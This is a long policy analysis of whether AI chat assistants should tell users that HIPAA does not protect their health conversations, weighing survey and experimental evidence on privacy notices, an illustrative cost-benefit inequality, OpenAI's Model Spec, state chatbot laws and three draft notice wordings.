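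The content of a notice may matter as much as its form. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey in which Liu and colleagues asked 846 adults in China how acceptable it would be for various recipients to have mental health information from a chatbot consultation. Respondents found this much less acceptable when they learned that the recipient would store the information or pass it on. A notice saying "the company keeps this chat and may use it for training", where that is true, might therefore influence people more than one about a statute. However, respondents were rating imagined cases, and many had disclosed personal information to chatbots despite saying they were very concerned.

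The table lists what researchers measured with each of the five main tools. None of the studies shows how many people would notice a message in ordinary use, because the researchers presented the tool to the participants.

| Study | What the user could do | Understanding | What people shared | Whether they were better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadi Nezhad and colleagues | Mask flagged details before sending; change two settings | Yes, by survey | Yes, in staged tasks | No |
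| Li and colleagues | Edit the transcript afterwards | Only people's own ratings | Yes, in interviews about job-seeking | Only whether the answers stayed useful to researchers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mask or generalise details before sending | Only in interviews | Yes, but with no comparison group | Only whether ChatGPT's answers stayed useful |
| Chen and colleagues | Read about policies and risks | Yes | No, only intentions | No |
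| Chong and colleagues | Acknowledge an alert; the tool masks identifiers itself | No | No | No |

### A notice about the law

No published study appears to have tested whether telling people that HIPAA does not cover a chat changes what they share in real health conversations. The closest evidence is mixed. In Hoofnagle and Urban's work, people changed their choices after learning the truth about privacy rules. But in Athey and colleagues' work, more information did not help students act on their preferences, and Ben-Shahar and Chilton found that simple notices had almost no effect.

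The evidence for Premise 3 is therefore mixed. A clear sentence would probably correct most readers' mistaken belief, though nobody has measured this for HIPAA. People do remove names and similar details when a tool finds these details and offers a quick way to mask them. This result doesn't depend on the legal fact, so a panel that never mentioned HIPAA might do just as well. There is no good evidence yet that a legal notice alone would lead people to share less, or that they would be better off if it did.

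Sharing less health information isn't clearly the right aim. If a notice led the woman to leave out the antidepressant as well as her name, she would get a worse answer, yet this would count as a greater success in a study that only tallied missing details. Researchers need to count identifying details separately from the medical facts that the question depends on.

A useful trial would randomly give people a legal notice, a masking button, both or neither, and then ask what they think the law protects. Comparing the four groups would show what the notice adds to the button. If 10% of people who ask health questions include their names, and a notice cuts that to 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study with ten students is far too small for this, but a company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users could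 easily include enough people.

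## Whether a warning would keep people from getting help

The notice might lead the woman with the lab report to delete her name and ask the same question, which is what its supporters want. But she might instead close the chat without asking, or ask whether "a medicine" is safe in pregnancy without naming it and get an answer too general to use. At worst, she might decide that discussing her health with anyone is risky, and not mention the antidepressant at her next appointment.

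Of these three harms, leaving out a detail is usually the mildest, and the assistant can often repair it by asking which drug she takes. Dropping the question matters a great deal if she has nobody else to ask, but hardly at all if she phones a pharmacist instead. Avoiding care is probably the rarest, but it can be far worse than the others. Premise 4, that the gain from the notice would exceed the harm, depends on how often each happens.

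Without a randomised trial of the notice itself, the closest evidence comes from postal surveys, search engines, school classrooms and a few experiments on chatbots.

### Dropping the question

Survey researchers have long wondered whether to promise confidentiality when they ask strangers to answer questions. *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen* (Hippler, Schwarz and Singer, 1990) describes three German experiments in which the promise made people less willing to take part.

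In June 1988, researchers wrote to 198 randomly chosen voters in the town of Viernheim and asked them to take part in a survey called "Citizen 1988". Half the letters also stressed that the survey was confidential and anonymous, and enclosed a leaflet on data protection. Of the 125 people the researchers reached, 41.9% of those who hadn't received the assurance agreed to take part, compared with 22.2% of those who had. In a university cafeteria, students were also less willing to take part when the assurance was longer.

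An experiment with 48 students suggests why. Those who got the leaflet expected more very personal questions and more that they would rather not answer. They also thought it more likely that their data would fall into the wrong hands, although the leaflet promised that it wouldn't. Hippler and colleagues suggest that people assume a speaker has a reason for raising a subject, so when a researcher brings up confidentiality, they infer that the questions will be sensitive. A single sentence promising anonymity had no significant effect on what students expected, though with so few students the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

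The notice about HIPAA might alarm people more than an assurance of confidentiality would, because it is bad news. But the German surveys seemed harmless until the leaflet arrived, whereas a woman who has just typed "antidepressant" and "pregnancy" already knows that the subject is sensitive. Hippler and colleagues expected assurances to do no damage in such cases. Consistent with that, *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a review of experiments, found that stronger assurances did not improve response in general but helped slightly when the questions were sensitive. The effect found in Viernheim therefore seems more likely in someone who pastes in a routine cholesterol result and had not thought of it as private. The woman also badly wants an answer, while people get little from filling in a survey, so she will probably tolerate more than the voters did.

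Counting early refusals can overstate how many people a warning deters. In Viernheim, 16 of the 26 people who had agreed without the leaflet returned the questionnaire, as did 12 of the 14 who had agreed despite it. That was 25.8% of the people reached without the leaflet and 19.0% of those reached with it. Hippler and colleagues call this difference marginally significant, but a standard test on their figures suggests that chance could easily have produced it. A company that counted how many people closed a chat just after the notice could also overestimate the notice's effect, because some of them would have given up soon anyway.

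People search the internet because they want to know something, so searches resemble health chats more closely than survey answers do. In June 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, was obtaining data from Google and other technology companies. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches before and after the leaks in the United States and ten of its trading partners. Their 282 search terms came from a government watch list, a list of embarrassing topics and Google's most popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers rated how likely a term was to get someone into trouble.

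In a summary published in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker reports that US searches for terms that might cause trouble with the government fell by about 5%. The researchers found no such fall when they ran the same test on the same date in 2012, so the time of year doesn't explain it.

The terms more relevant to a health notice are those that could embarrass someone in front of people she knows, such as "eating disorder". People outside the US searched less for terms likely to cause trouble with a friend, but Americans' searches for them did not fall significantly. This is only partly reassuring, because Marthews and Tucker found that American searches did fall for terms that raters considered more privacy-sensitive. Those ratings probably partly reflect fear of the government, so it is hard to tell which worry caused the drop.

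Other evidence on the leaks is mixed. *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a later chapter by Tucker and Marthews, also reports chilling effects on Wikipedia use and the expression of controversial opinions. But *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, which covers May 2013 to January 2014, found that the public's behaviour had hardly changed. In a Pew Research Center survey, 22% of US adults said they had changed how they used some technology at least somewhat. If those changes were small, they could have had little effect on what the public as a whole searched for.

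The search data don't show what happened to the people who stopped searching. Google publishes only relative search volumes, so someone who stopped searching for "eating disorder" may have asked a doctor, switched to another search engine or done nothing. The leaks were also about a government, and people learned of them through weeks of news coverage. They are therefore a poor guide to how a warning would affect someone asking about cholesterol, though they are more relevant to someone asking about abortion in a state that bans it, who may well fear the authorities.

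### Withholding the facts

Someone who keeps chatting after a warning may still withhold information. How much people reveal depends partly on cues that have little to do with the risk. In *Strangers on a Plane*, John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) asked 200 students whether they had done 15 embarrassing or illegal things. On average, students admitted to 17% of them on an official-looking university page and 21% on a plain one. They admitted to 28% on a page titled "How BAD Are U???" with a cartoon devil, even though other students had rated that page far less secure than the official one.

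John and colleagues tested whether a reminder about privacy would change this. Before the survey, some of the 769 participants practised spotting phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords, while others practised spotting endangered fish. After the fish task, people again admitted to more on the silly page, 33% against 29% on the official one. After the phishing task, people admitted to about as much on both pages. The reminder had no significant effect on admissions overall, and seems to have removed only the extra candour that the silly page produced.

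This finding gives some support for the notice. An assistant's warm, chatty manner may lower people's guard much as the cartoon devil did, without making their information any safer. A notice that removed only that extra openness would do little harm. However, the phishing task is about criminals somewhere else, while the notice is about the company that receives the message, so the notice might discourage disclosure more. The students also lost nothing by keeping quiet, whereas the woman needs to name her medicine to get a useful answer.

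John and colleagues point out that a reminder can leave people better or worse off, depending on whether they were too relaxed or too worried to begin with. Someone who thinks HIPAA covers her chat is too relaxed, at least about the law. Someone who already distrusts the company may be holding back more than she should, and a warning would lead her to share even less.

The same paper observes that marketers may get the most private information when they promise the least protection for it. An AI company therefore has a commercial reason to oppose the notice by arguing that it might deter people, though that argument may still be correct.

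In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) tested something closer to a privacy statement in a chat. They had 127 people in the United States talk to a chatbot twice, about a day apart, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. The chatbot introduced itself to about half of them as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember the conversation, and to the rest as a "friendly companion" that would.

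When people talked about loneliness first, they were less comfortable with the companion, which would remember the conversation, than with the stranger (5.2 out of 7, compared with just under 6). When they had already talked about hobbies, the difference in comfort disappeared, and they enjoyed the conversation about loneliness more with the companion. Their ratings of their own honesty did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. Their answers averaged 71 words with the companion and 84 with the stranger, but that difference could be chance.

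In their comments, one person who had talked to the companion said they kept their replies vague, and another said they left out names and anything else that could identify someone. The notice is meant to encourage people to leave out names, but it might do harm by making their replies vague. A word count would not distinguish between these two effects.

The experiment suggests that people can feel uneasy about a chatbot's memory without saying much less. But it combined the statement about memory with the idea of a stranger or a companion, so either could have affected how comfortable people felt. The conversations also lasted only about four minutes, and nobody needed medical help. Cox and colleagues logged what everyone wrote, though they did not inspect it, and this included people who had been told that the chatbot would not remember. Their extra comfort therefore rested partly on a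 mistaken belief about what happened to their words, much like the comfort of people who wrongly assume that HIPAA protects what they tell a chatbot.

How much a warning could deter people depends on how freely they already talk to chatbots. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, found less openness than is usually expected. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The average willingness to disclose private information was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by text and 3.85 with a chatbot.

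The difference between the chatbot and the doctor in person is clear, but the difference between the chatbot and the doctor by text could be due to chance. The text condition is also hard to interpret because people in it tended to agree (5.12 out of 7) that they had been chatting with a machine. The study may therefore have measured the effect of typing more than the effect of artificial intelligence.

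If people already hold back from chatbots, they have less openness to lose when they see a notice. But Alsaad and colleagues assigned participants to a chatbot, whereas the woman chose to use one. People who turn to AI because it will not judge them may be much more open than the average participant, and an accurate notice about HIPAA would not take away that reason to confide in it.

### Avoiding care

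The most serious harm from a warning would be that someone stops seeking help of any kind. Fear of exposure keeps some people away from doctors, even though doctors have a duty of confidentiality. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of high school students, 86% of those with a regular source of care said they would go to their regular doctor for a physical illness, but only 57% would go there with questions about pregnancy, AIDS or substance abuse that they wanted to keep private. Only about a third of the students knew they had a right to confidentiality for specific health issues.

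A randomised trial shows that what the doctor says about confidentiality can change these intentions. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues had 562 students at three Californian high schools listen to a recording of a visit to the doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with limits in another, and did not mention it in the third. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire.

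| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Students willing to return to that doctor |
|---|---|
| Promised it without conditions | 72% |
| Promised it with limits | 62% |
| Did not mention it | 53% |

Either promise also made students more willing to talk about sex, drugs and mental health. With a promise, 46.5% were willing, compared with 39% without one.

The ten-point drop between a complete promise and a limited one is the most relevant figure for someone who thinks HIPAA covers her chat. The notice might discourage her more than that drop suggests, because it would tell her that a whole layer of protection is missing, and none of the students heard a doctor say anything like that. The 53% is more relevant to someone with no view of the law, because the students did not feel safe when the doctor said nothing about privacy. If wary chatbot users also assume the worst when nobody mentions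 privacy, a notice that included some real protection could make them more willing to ask.

These percentages may not apply directly to warnings from AI assistants. The students were responding to a recording and saying what they would do. Adolescents also tend to worry that their parents, who may be in the waiting room, will find out. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, describes fear that a doctor will tell their parents as a reason some minors delay or forgo treatment. For most adults, having information on a company's servers is a more remote threat.

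Refusing to return to one doctor is also different from giving up on medical care. A person who leaves a chat because of the notice might go to a clinic instead, and reading "HIPAA does not cover this chat" could even encourage that by reminding her that HIPAA does cover the clinic. But people who turned to AI because they could not afford a doctor may go without care if they leave the chat.

### What therapists tell their clients

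Therapists commonly give a similar warning. At the start, they explain that what a client says will stay private except in cases such as a serious danger to someone's life, child abuse or a court order. They tell this to people in distress, and accept that some clients will say less as a result. If therapists are right to do this, it seems odd to excuse a technology company from giving any warning.

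People who wrongly believe their conversations are protected can also be harmed when they find out otherwise. Suppose a woman tells an assistant about an overdose because she thinks the law protects the conversation, and a year later her husband's lawyer reads it out in a custody hearing. She has lost her privacy, and she may not confide in her next therapist either. She kept talking because the company didn't warn her, but she would probably have wanted to know before she started that the law didn't protect what she said.

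There is less evidence about the effect of this practice than one might expect. The closest test is Ford and colleagues' trial, where the limited promise did no worse than saying nothing and appears to have done better (62% against 53%), though that difference falls just short of significance by a standard test. *A Matter of Trust* also reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality seem to make adolescents more willing to raise sensitive topics. But it cites research by Zucker and colleagues in which most adolescents had never had such a conversation with their mental health provider, so the comparison overstates how widespread the practice is.

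The complete promise did best, at 72%, but doctors often cannot honestly make it because the law requires them to report certain things. Ford and colleagues did not recommend making it anyway, and concluded that researchers still needed to find a way to explain the limits without putting adolescents off.

A therapist promises confidentiality and then lists the exceptions, so the client learns mainly that she is protected, whereas the sample notice about HIPAA contains no promise. A company that wanted to follow the therapist's example would need a true assurance to include with its warning, such as OpenAI's commitment not to train its foundation models on synced medical records. A therapist also explains confidentiality before the client has said anything, while a language model can respond only after the woman has sent her report.

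The comparison therefore refutes the claim that vulnerable people should never be told about the limits of their privacy. It does not show that this notice is harmless, or that a crisis is a good time to give it. A therapist does not begin with the exceptions to confidentiality when a new client arrives in tears and says she has taken too many pills.

### When the notice does more good than harm

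The benefits and harms can go into one inequality. Let *q* be the share of warned users who usefully trim what they share, and *b* the average benefit to each of them. Let *d* be the share whom the notice deters, in any of the three ways, and *h* the average harm to each. Everyone else suffers a small annoyance, *a*. The notice does net good only if:

*qb* > *dh* + (1 − *q* − *d*)*a*

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people see the notice, 500 of them usefully trim their messages, and 100 are deterred from getting help. Leaving annoyance aside, the notice does more good than harm only if the average harm to each person deterred is less than five times the average benefit to each person who trims.

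This condition may be harder to meet than it sounds, because most names left in a chat never cause any trouble, so *b* is a small chance of a serious harm. So is *h*, since most dropped questions have no consequences either. If a serious leak and a serious medical harm are about equally bad, a dropped question or a missing fact must be less than five times as likely to end in a serious medical harm as a name left in is to end in a serious leak. For most health questions, nobody knows either probability.

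The limit of five also depends on the invented 1% deterrence rate, and the evidence does not rule out much higher rates. If the notice deterred 5% of people, about the size of the fall in government-sensitive searches after the Snowden leaks, it would deter as many people as it helped, and *h* would have to be smaller than *b*. If it deterred 10%, matching the ten-point gap between the two promises in the classroom trial, *h* would have to be less than half of *b*. But a notice with a button for removing names might lead far more than 5% of people to trim their messages, as such tools did in small studies.

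The notice annoys each person only slightly, but in the example it annoys 9,400 people. If being interrupted is even a nineteenth as bad as removing a name is good, the annoyance cancels nearly all of the benefit, even if the notice deters no one from getting help.

Someone who thinks people are owed the truth can also count a benefit for those who learn something from the notice, whether or not they act on it. If the notice corrected 3,000 people, and each correction was worth a tenth of *b*, the limit on *h* would rise from five times *b* to eight times *b*. Counting this benefit is reasonable, but its size is a moral judgement, and a supporter of the notice could choose whatever value gave the result they wanted.

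An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose that, of the 100 people whom the notice deters, 80 leave out a fact and suffer a harm of half *b* each, 18 drop the question and suffer 5*b* each, and 2 avoid care and suffer 200*b* each. The total harm is 530*b*, which is more than the benefit of 500*b*, and about three-quarters of it falls on the two who avoid care. A trial could easily miss such people and find only a mild average effect.

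The notice would also deter some people more than others. In the 1993 survey, students were much less willing to see their regular doctor about pregnancy or drugs than about a physical illness. The people most easily put off are likely to be those with something they badly want to hide, and some of them would also be harmed most by going without advice. They may also benefit most from removing their names, so a single estimate of the notice's benefits and harms for all health questions is not much use.

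### Three different messages

The table applies the same inequality to three messages. All the inputs are invented. One unit is the benefit of removing a name from a cholesterol question, and the annoyance to each of the other users is a twentieth of a unit. The rate of deterrence is very uncertain, so the last column gives the largest number of people, out of 10,000, whom the notice could deter while still doing net good.

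| Message | People who usefully trim | Benefit to each | Harm to each person deterred | Most people it could deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine cholesterol result | 500 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| A question about abortion in a state that bans it | 1,500 | 50 | 60 | About 1,240 |
| A message from a suicidal user | 500 | 10 | 1,000 | 4 |

Little is at stake with the cholesterol result, because the person can probably ask her doctor and few people would care to learn her LDL level. Annoyance cancels about 475 of the 500 units of benefit, so the warning could deter only a dozen people before it did more harm than good. If it annoyed nobody, it could deter 250. The main objection to warning people about routine results is therefore that the warning is a nuisance. It may also make an ordinary blood test seem like something to hide.

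A question about abortion has much larger stakes. A chat can become evidence, and in a state that bans abortion, a name, a town and a date could be very useful to a prosecutor. The user may be able to leave out her name and town without getting a worse answer, but the answer may depend on how many weeks pregnant she is. Dropping the question can also harm her badly, because a delay of a week or two may rule out some of her options. The women Kaleva and colleagues interviewed about reproductive health already considered chatbots risky, so some of them might learn little from the notice.

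The result for abortion also depends on where the user lives. If abortion is legal in her state, the benefit of trimming might be 5 units instead of 50, and the notice would then do more harm than good if it deterred more than about 118 people. A deterrence rate of 5% would mean 500 people, which is well below the limit in the state with the ban but far above it where abortion is legal, even though users in both might ask the same question in the same words.

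For a suicidal user, the calculation weighs strongly against an immediate notice. She may benefit from privacy as much as anyone, and a record of suicidal thoughts could hurt her later in a custody case or a job application. But if the notice ended the conversation for even 5 people in 10,000, the harm would outweigh the benefit to the 500 who removed a name. If the privacy benefit were ten times larger, the limit would still be only 49 people, or about half of one per cent. Ford and colleagues' trial had fewer than 200 students in each group, so even a trial of that quality could not show that deterrence was this rare. She can also leave most of her privacy decisions until the next day, but if she abandons the conversation tonight, it may have been her only attempt to get help.

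## Who should give the notice, when, and in what words

The model receives the woman's message only after she sends it, so a warning in its reply comes too late for that message. Only software that runs earlier, such as the app, a browser extension or the phone's operating system, can warn her before she sends her lab report.

Even that software can act too late. Many apps start uploading a file as soon as the user selects it, so a check on the send button would run after the report had begun uploading. And if the app sends her draft to the company's servers to look for health details, the company already has them. The check has to run on her device, but Zhou and colleagues found that the smaller models that fit there miss more details.

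The model can sometimes warn her in time. She might ask whether to upload her whole chart, or the model might need to know the dose and could ask for it while telling her to leave out her name. The model might also be sending the data itself, as an agent filling in a pharmacy's online form. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, an assistant that asks the user to confirm a sensitive action should explain what information it will send and to whom.

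### Five policies for one lab report

Under the most restrained policy, the assistant answers truthfully if the woman asks about privacy and otherwise never raises it. This interrupts nobody, and someone who cares about privacy can find out with one question. But a person who believes HIPAA covers her chat has no reason to ask. The woman would get a good answer about her antidepressant and go on believing the law protects her report.

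A company could show every user a single notice at first use. The notice would appear before the user has shared anything, and it wouldn't make a medical question seem shameful. The company also knows which product the user is using and roughly where they are. But the user will probably have forgotten the notice by the time they paste in a medical report. Showing it at their first health question would help, though their memory of it would still have faded by the time they asked another one weeks later.

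If the interface shows a notice whenever it detects health details, a user can see it before her medical report leaves her phone. The notice can be one fixed sentence that the company's lawyers have checked, with a button beside it that removes her name. But she would see the notice so often that she would probably stop reading it. The software would also react in much the same way to a novelist's description of an invented patient.

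If the model gives the notice in its reply, it can answer the user's question first. It can also relate the notice to the question, for example by explaining that the answer depended on the drug and not on the user's name, and the user can ask what the notice means. However, by then the company already has the medical information. The wording will also vary from one chat to the next, which makes mistakes harder to catch.

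The narrowest policy is for the model to give a notice only when a user shows a false belief about privacy or is about to share identifying details that the answer doesn't need. Few of these notices would be unnecessary. Direct clinical identifiers were rare in Zaman and Hoque's logs, and would trigger about one notice for every four people with the median number of conversations. Counting names would raise that rate, but names had been removed from the logs, so the size of the increase is unknown.

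The narrow policy misses most people who wrongly think HIPAA applies, because they never mention that belief. Suppose a third of 1,000 users hold it, and 5% of that third (an invented figure) write something that reveals it. The model would correct about 17 people and miss more than 300, including the woman, who wrote nothing about the law. Her name is already in the report, so the model could only suggest leaving it out next time.

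| Policy | Can it protect the report she is sending? | Does it reach someone who never mentions privacy? | Notices for the median user in the donated logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only if asked | No | No | None |
| One notice at first use | Yes, if she remembers it | Yes | 1 |
| Interface notice when it detects health details | Yes | Yes | About 16 |
| Sentence in the reply to every health disclosure | No | Yes | About 16 |
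| Sentence only for a false belief or needless identifiers | Only if she announces her plan first | Only if identifiers are involved | Few, but nobody has counted |

Combining these approaches would serve her better than using any one alone. The interface could offer to remove names and record numbers before she sends them, without mentioning the law. It could also show one legal notice when she asks her first health question. After that, the model would raise privacy only when the narrow policy calls for it.

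### The duty not to imply confidentiality

An assistant can fail the woman by saying nothing about privacy, but leading her to think her chat is confidential is worse. Whether it should volunteer a warning depends on how the benefits compare with the harms. The duty not to imply confidentiality depends much less on that comparison, because the company itself would be causing her mistake. The FTC objected to GoodRx's and BetterHelp's HIPAA seals for this reason.

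A product can imply confidentiality without using the word, for example with a padlock beside the chat or an invitation to a "safe space". OpenAI's Model Spec approves the reply "Your secret's safe with me!" to a user who jokingly tells the assistant that it is her favourite AI and asks it not to tell the others. The reply misleads nobody there, but in response to news of a pregnancy it would be a promise of confidentiality that the company has not made.

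The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Valerie Foushee, would forbid companies to "represent that the input data or chat log of a user is confidential" or to imply that a chatbot's output is equivalent to a licensed health professional's. Companies would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but not that the chat lacks medical confidentiality. The bill's text is dated 9 July 2026 and is not law.

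The ban is too broad because it has no exception for true claims. From January, a company whose chatbot meets California's definition will owe users the same confidentiality that a health care provider owes patients. If Foushee's bill passed as written, the company could break federal law by telling users so. The bill's definition of a chatbot leaves out some systems with a narrow purpose, which might exempt a hospital's appointment bot but not a general assistant.

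The two duties overlap when a user reveals that she thinks the conversation is confidential. If she writes "this stays between us, right?" and the assistant only answers her question about the drug, she could reasonably take that as a yes. The assistant should therefore correct her to avoid implying confidentiality, even if nobody ever shows that notices change what people share.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

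OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. The company ranks its rules by how easily they can be overridden. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, but operators and users can override a user-level rule with explicit instructions. Context alone can override a guideline.

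Under the user-level honesty rule, the assistant should not mislead people by stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding facts that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". It should also be forthright about its knowledge, capabilities and actions, especially anything that might surprise a reasonable user.

The honesty rule clearly supports telling the woman the truth if she asks whether HIPAA protects the chat, and correcting her if she says it does. It leaves open whether the model should tell everyone without being asked. A supporter of the notice could argue that anyone who thinks HIPAA applies would be surprised to learn that it doesn't. But what the company does with a chat is arguably not the assistant's own action, and a model with no sign that the woman is mistaken is not deliberately withholding anything from her.

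One of OpenAI's guidelines gives a little more support. The company wants the assistant to point out briefly when a conversation may conflict with the user's long-term goals, including by mentioning default settings that work against them. If the woman has said she wants to keep her pregnancy private, the setting that allows training on her chats seems to be one of those defaults.

Other guidelines count against a routine notice. The assistant should avoid excessive disclaimers, unsolicited personal comments, and repeating what it has already told the user in the same conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant also reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. OpenAI still requires a short disclaimer with medical information, saying that the assistant is not a professional or recommending that the user see one, so a privacy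 notice would often be the second disclaimer in the reply.

The Spec's section "Protect people's privacy" concerns requests for information about other people, so it is less relevant here than its title suggests. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. The approved response provides the spreadsheet without commenting on privacy.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI, the update clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both are relevant to a user who assumes an assistant must keep her medical information confidential as a doctor would, although OpenAI's summary of the changes does not mention privacy.

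Operators can override the honesty rule, which is a more serious gap. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells its bot to deflect questions about the model behind it, and the approved reply begins "I'm not sure". An operator could try the same with questions about confidentiality, though OpenAI warns that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies. A ban on falsely claiming or implying confidentiality should be a root rule, so that no operator could switch it off.

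### What the model may not know

The woman's message can look the same whether she types it into ChatGPT, a start-up's wellness app or her hospital's portal. OpenAI acknowledges that when a business builds on its models, the assistant cannot detect whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees. The model may therefore have no information about whether HIPAA applies, or whether she has already seen a banner saying that it doesn't.

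An expert told the trade publication Healthcare Brew that operators who build a product on another firm's model cannot always answer questions about how that firm handles data. The user's country is also uncertain. A cholesterol result in milligrams per decilitre suggests that the user is in the United States, but that is too weak a basis for a legal statement.

The operator should state in the system prompt, as far as it knows, whether a HIPAA agreement covers the product, which country the user is in, and whether the interface has already shown a notice. It could also supply approved wording for the notice. If the model lacks these facts, it could make its statement conditional, as in "Unless your hospital or insurer provides this chat, HIPAA probably doesn't cover it." It could also leave out the law and say "I don't need your name," which is usually true whichever law applies. OpenAI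 already tells its models to omit inessential details they are unsure of.

### Notices that companies already give

Legislators have been quick to require notices in chatbots, but not a notice that chats lack medical confidentiality. In March, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) reported that the Future of Privacy Forum was following 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. It sorts the leading bills and laws by more than a dozen features, which include disclaimers about professional advice but no notice about medical confidentiality.

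The most common requirement is that the chatbot disclose that it is not human. The table combines the tracker's intervals with the effective dates in *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, an April 2026 summary by the law firm Orrick. All four laws concern companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user, so they may not apply to the woman's assistant.

| State | In force from | What the company must repeat | How often |
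|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | That the user is talking to an AI | Every three hours |
| California | 1 January 2026 | A reminder for minors | Every three hours |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | That the user is talking to an AI | Every three hours; hourly for minors |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | A reminder for minors to take a break | Every three hours |

Foushee's bill would require the AI notice before the first output, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks. A regulator can easily check a fixed interval, but the timing has no connection to what the user is sharing. The woman might paste in her report, read the answer and leave within ten minutes, so she would not see a reminder that appears every three hours. A teenager in Washington who talks to a companion chatbot all evening could see several, even if he only discusses football.

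Utah's law goes further than a notice. According to Gluck and Fryc, it requires a notice that the chatbot is not human and also restricts advertising and the collection or sharing of data. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) lists Utah among the states that allow limited use of AI in mental health care under strict disclosure and privacy conditions.

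An Apple rule has led to a notice closer to the one the woman needs. In November 2025 Apple began requiring developers to get users' explicit permission before sharing their data with another company's AI. Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, responded by adding a notice to its sign-up process in early 2026. Its co-founder Daniel Reid Cahn told Healthcare Brew that Ash's earlier privacy policy had mentioned outside partners but had not named companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The new notice names them and states that they may receive users' messages to generate responses, but will not store the conversations or train on them. Users tick a box to agree.

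Apple's rule shows that a company that controls an app store can change what many developers tell their users without a new law. The notice names who receives the messages, which people can understand without knowing the law. But it appears at sign-up, so users may have forgotten it by the time they describe a panic attack, and its assurances do not tell them whether HIPAA applies. Apple's rule covers data that an app sends to a third party, so it probably would not require a similar notice when ChatGPT's own app sends a lab report to OpenAI.

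### Emergencies, minors and repetition

If a message suggests immediate danger, such as suicidal intent, an overdose or chest pain, the assistant should not volunteer a privacy notice. The earlier break-even calculation supports this, as do OpenAI's rules on mental health conversations. Under those rules, the assistant should never change the subject or quit, and opening a reply to a suicidal user with "I am not a therapist" is a violation. Opening with a line about HIPAA would help the user even less. If the user asks whether the chat is confidential, the assistant should answer truthfully in one sentence and return to the user's safety.

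The interface needs the same exception, but software on a phone will miss some emergencies, so a privacy panel should never block a message or require a click. The browser extension Casper makes users acknowledge an alert before sending a medical message, which would delay a message from someone who has just taken too many pills.

Minors need different information. Many worry more about their parents finding out than about a company storing what they share, so a sentence about HIPAA may not address their concern. Since December 2025, the Model Spec has included principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI wants the model to encourage them to involve a parent or another trusted adult when there is a credible risk, and to refuse to help them conceal harm. An assistant that promises a 15-year-old secrecy could therefore mislead her about its own behaviour as well as the law.

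A notice for teenagers should explain who might see the chat, without naming statutes. It should also include a true assurance if there is one, since the students in Ford and colleagues' trial responded at least as well to a limited promise as to no promise. Foushee's bill would make one possible by banning companies from training on the chats of users they know, or should know, are under 18. Because companies often won't know a user's age, the standard notice should be simple enough for a 14-year-old to understand.

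One legal notice per person is enough until something changes, for example if she connects her hospital records or the company loosens its terms. The interface should record that the notice has been shown, because a model may not remember earlier conversations. Correcting a user's false belief should not count towards the limit, since she has raised the subject herself. The offer to remove a name can appear whenever the software finds one, provided the user can turn these offers off.

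### Three draft notices

The first draft is for the interface, before she sends the report:

> This report shows your name and patient number. You can remove them and still get a full answer.

The draft is 18 words long, short enough to read at a glance, and neutral in tone. It makes no legal claim, so it works equally well in a hospital's portal or in Germany. Its second sentence would be false if she wanted a letter to her insurer, because the letter would need her name. The draft also doesn't address her belief about HIPAA, and she might assume that everything it doesn't flag is safe to share.

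The second is for her first health question in an ordinary consumer product in the US:

> HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not cover this chat. Other laws and our policy limit what we do with it. Include the medical details you need help with, but leave out names and ID numbers.

This is true of ordinary consumer chats but could be false in a product provided by a hospital. The second sentence keeps her from concluding that no law applies, and the third discourages her from leaving out the drug. With these additions, the notice is 38 words long and sounds like small print. Someone who only skims the opening could see "health privacy law" and feel reassured, so the box needs a heading such as "Not protected by HIPAA".

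The third is the model's reply if she asks whether this stays between them:

> What you tell me here won't stay private the way it would with a doctor. The company that runs this chat may keep a copy, and a court could order the company to hand it over. You don't need to give your name. Which antidepressant are you taking?

Forty words would be a lot for an unprompted warning but are reasonable for an answer to a direct question. The reply ends by returning to her problem, which may make her less likely to leave. The reply is slightly unfair to the company, because courts can sometimes obtain a doctor's records too. Its first sentence could also be wrong in a hospital's portal. Mentioning a court would seem melodramatic to someone asking about cholesterol, but it may be the most useful part for someone asking about abortion in a state that bans it.

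All three are better than "Please don't share sensitive health information," because the woman would have to withhold the name of the drug she is asking about to follow that instruction.

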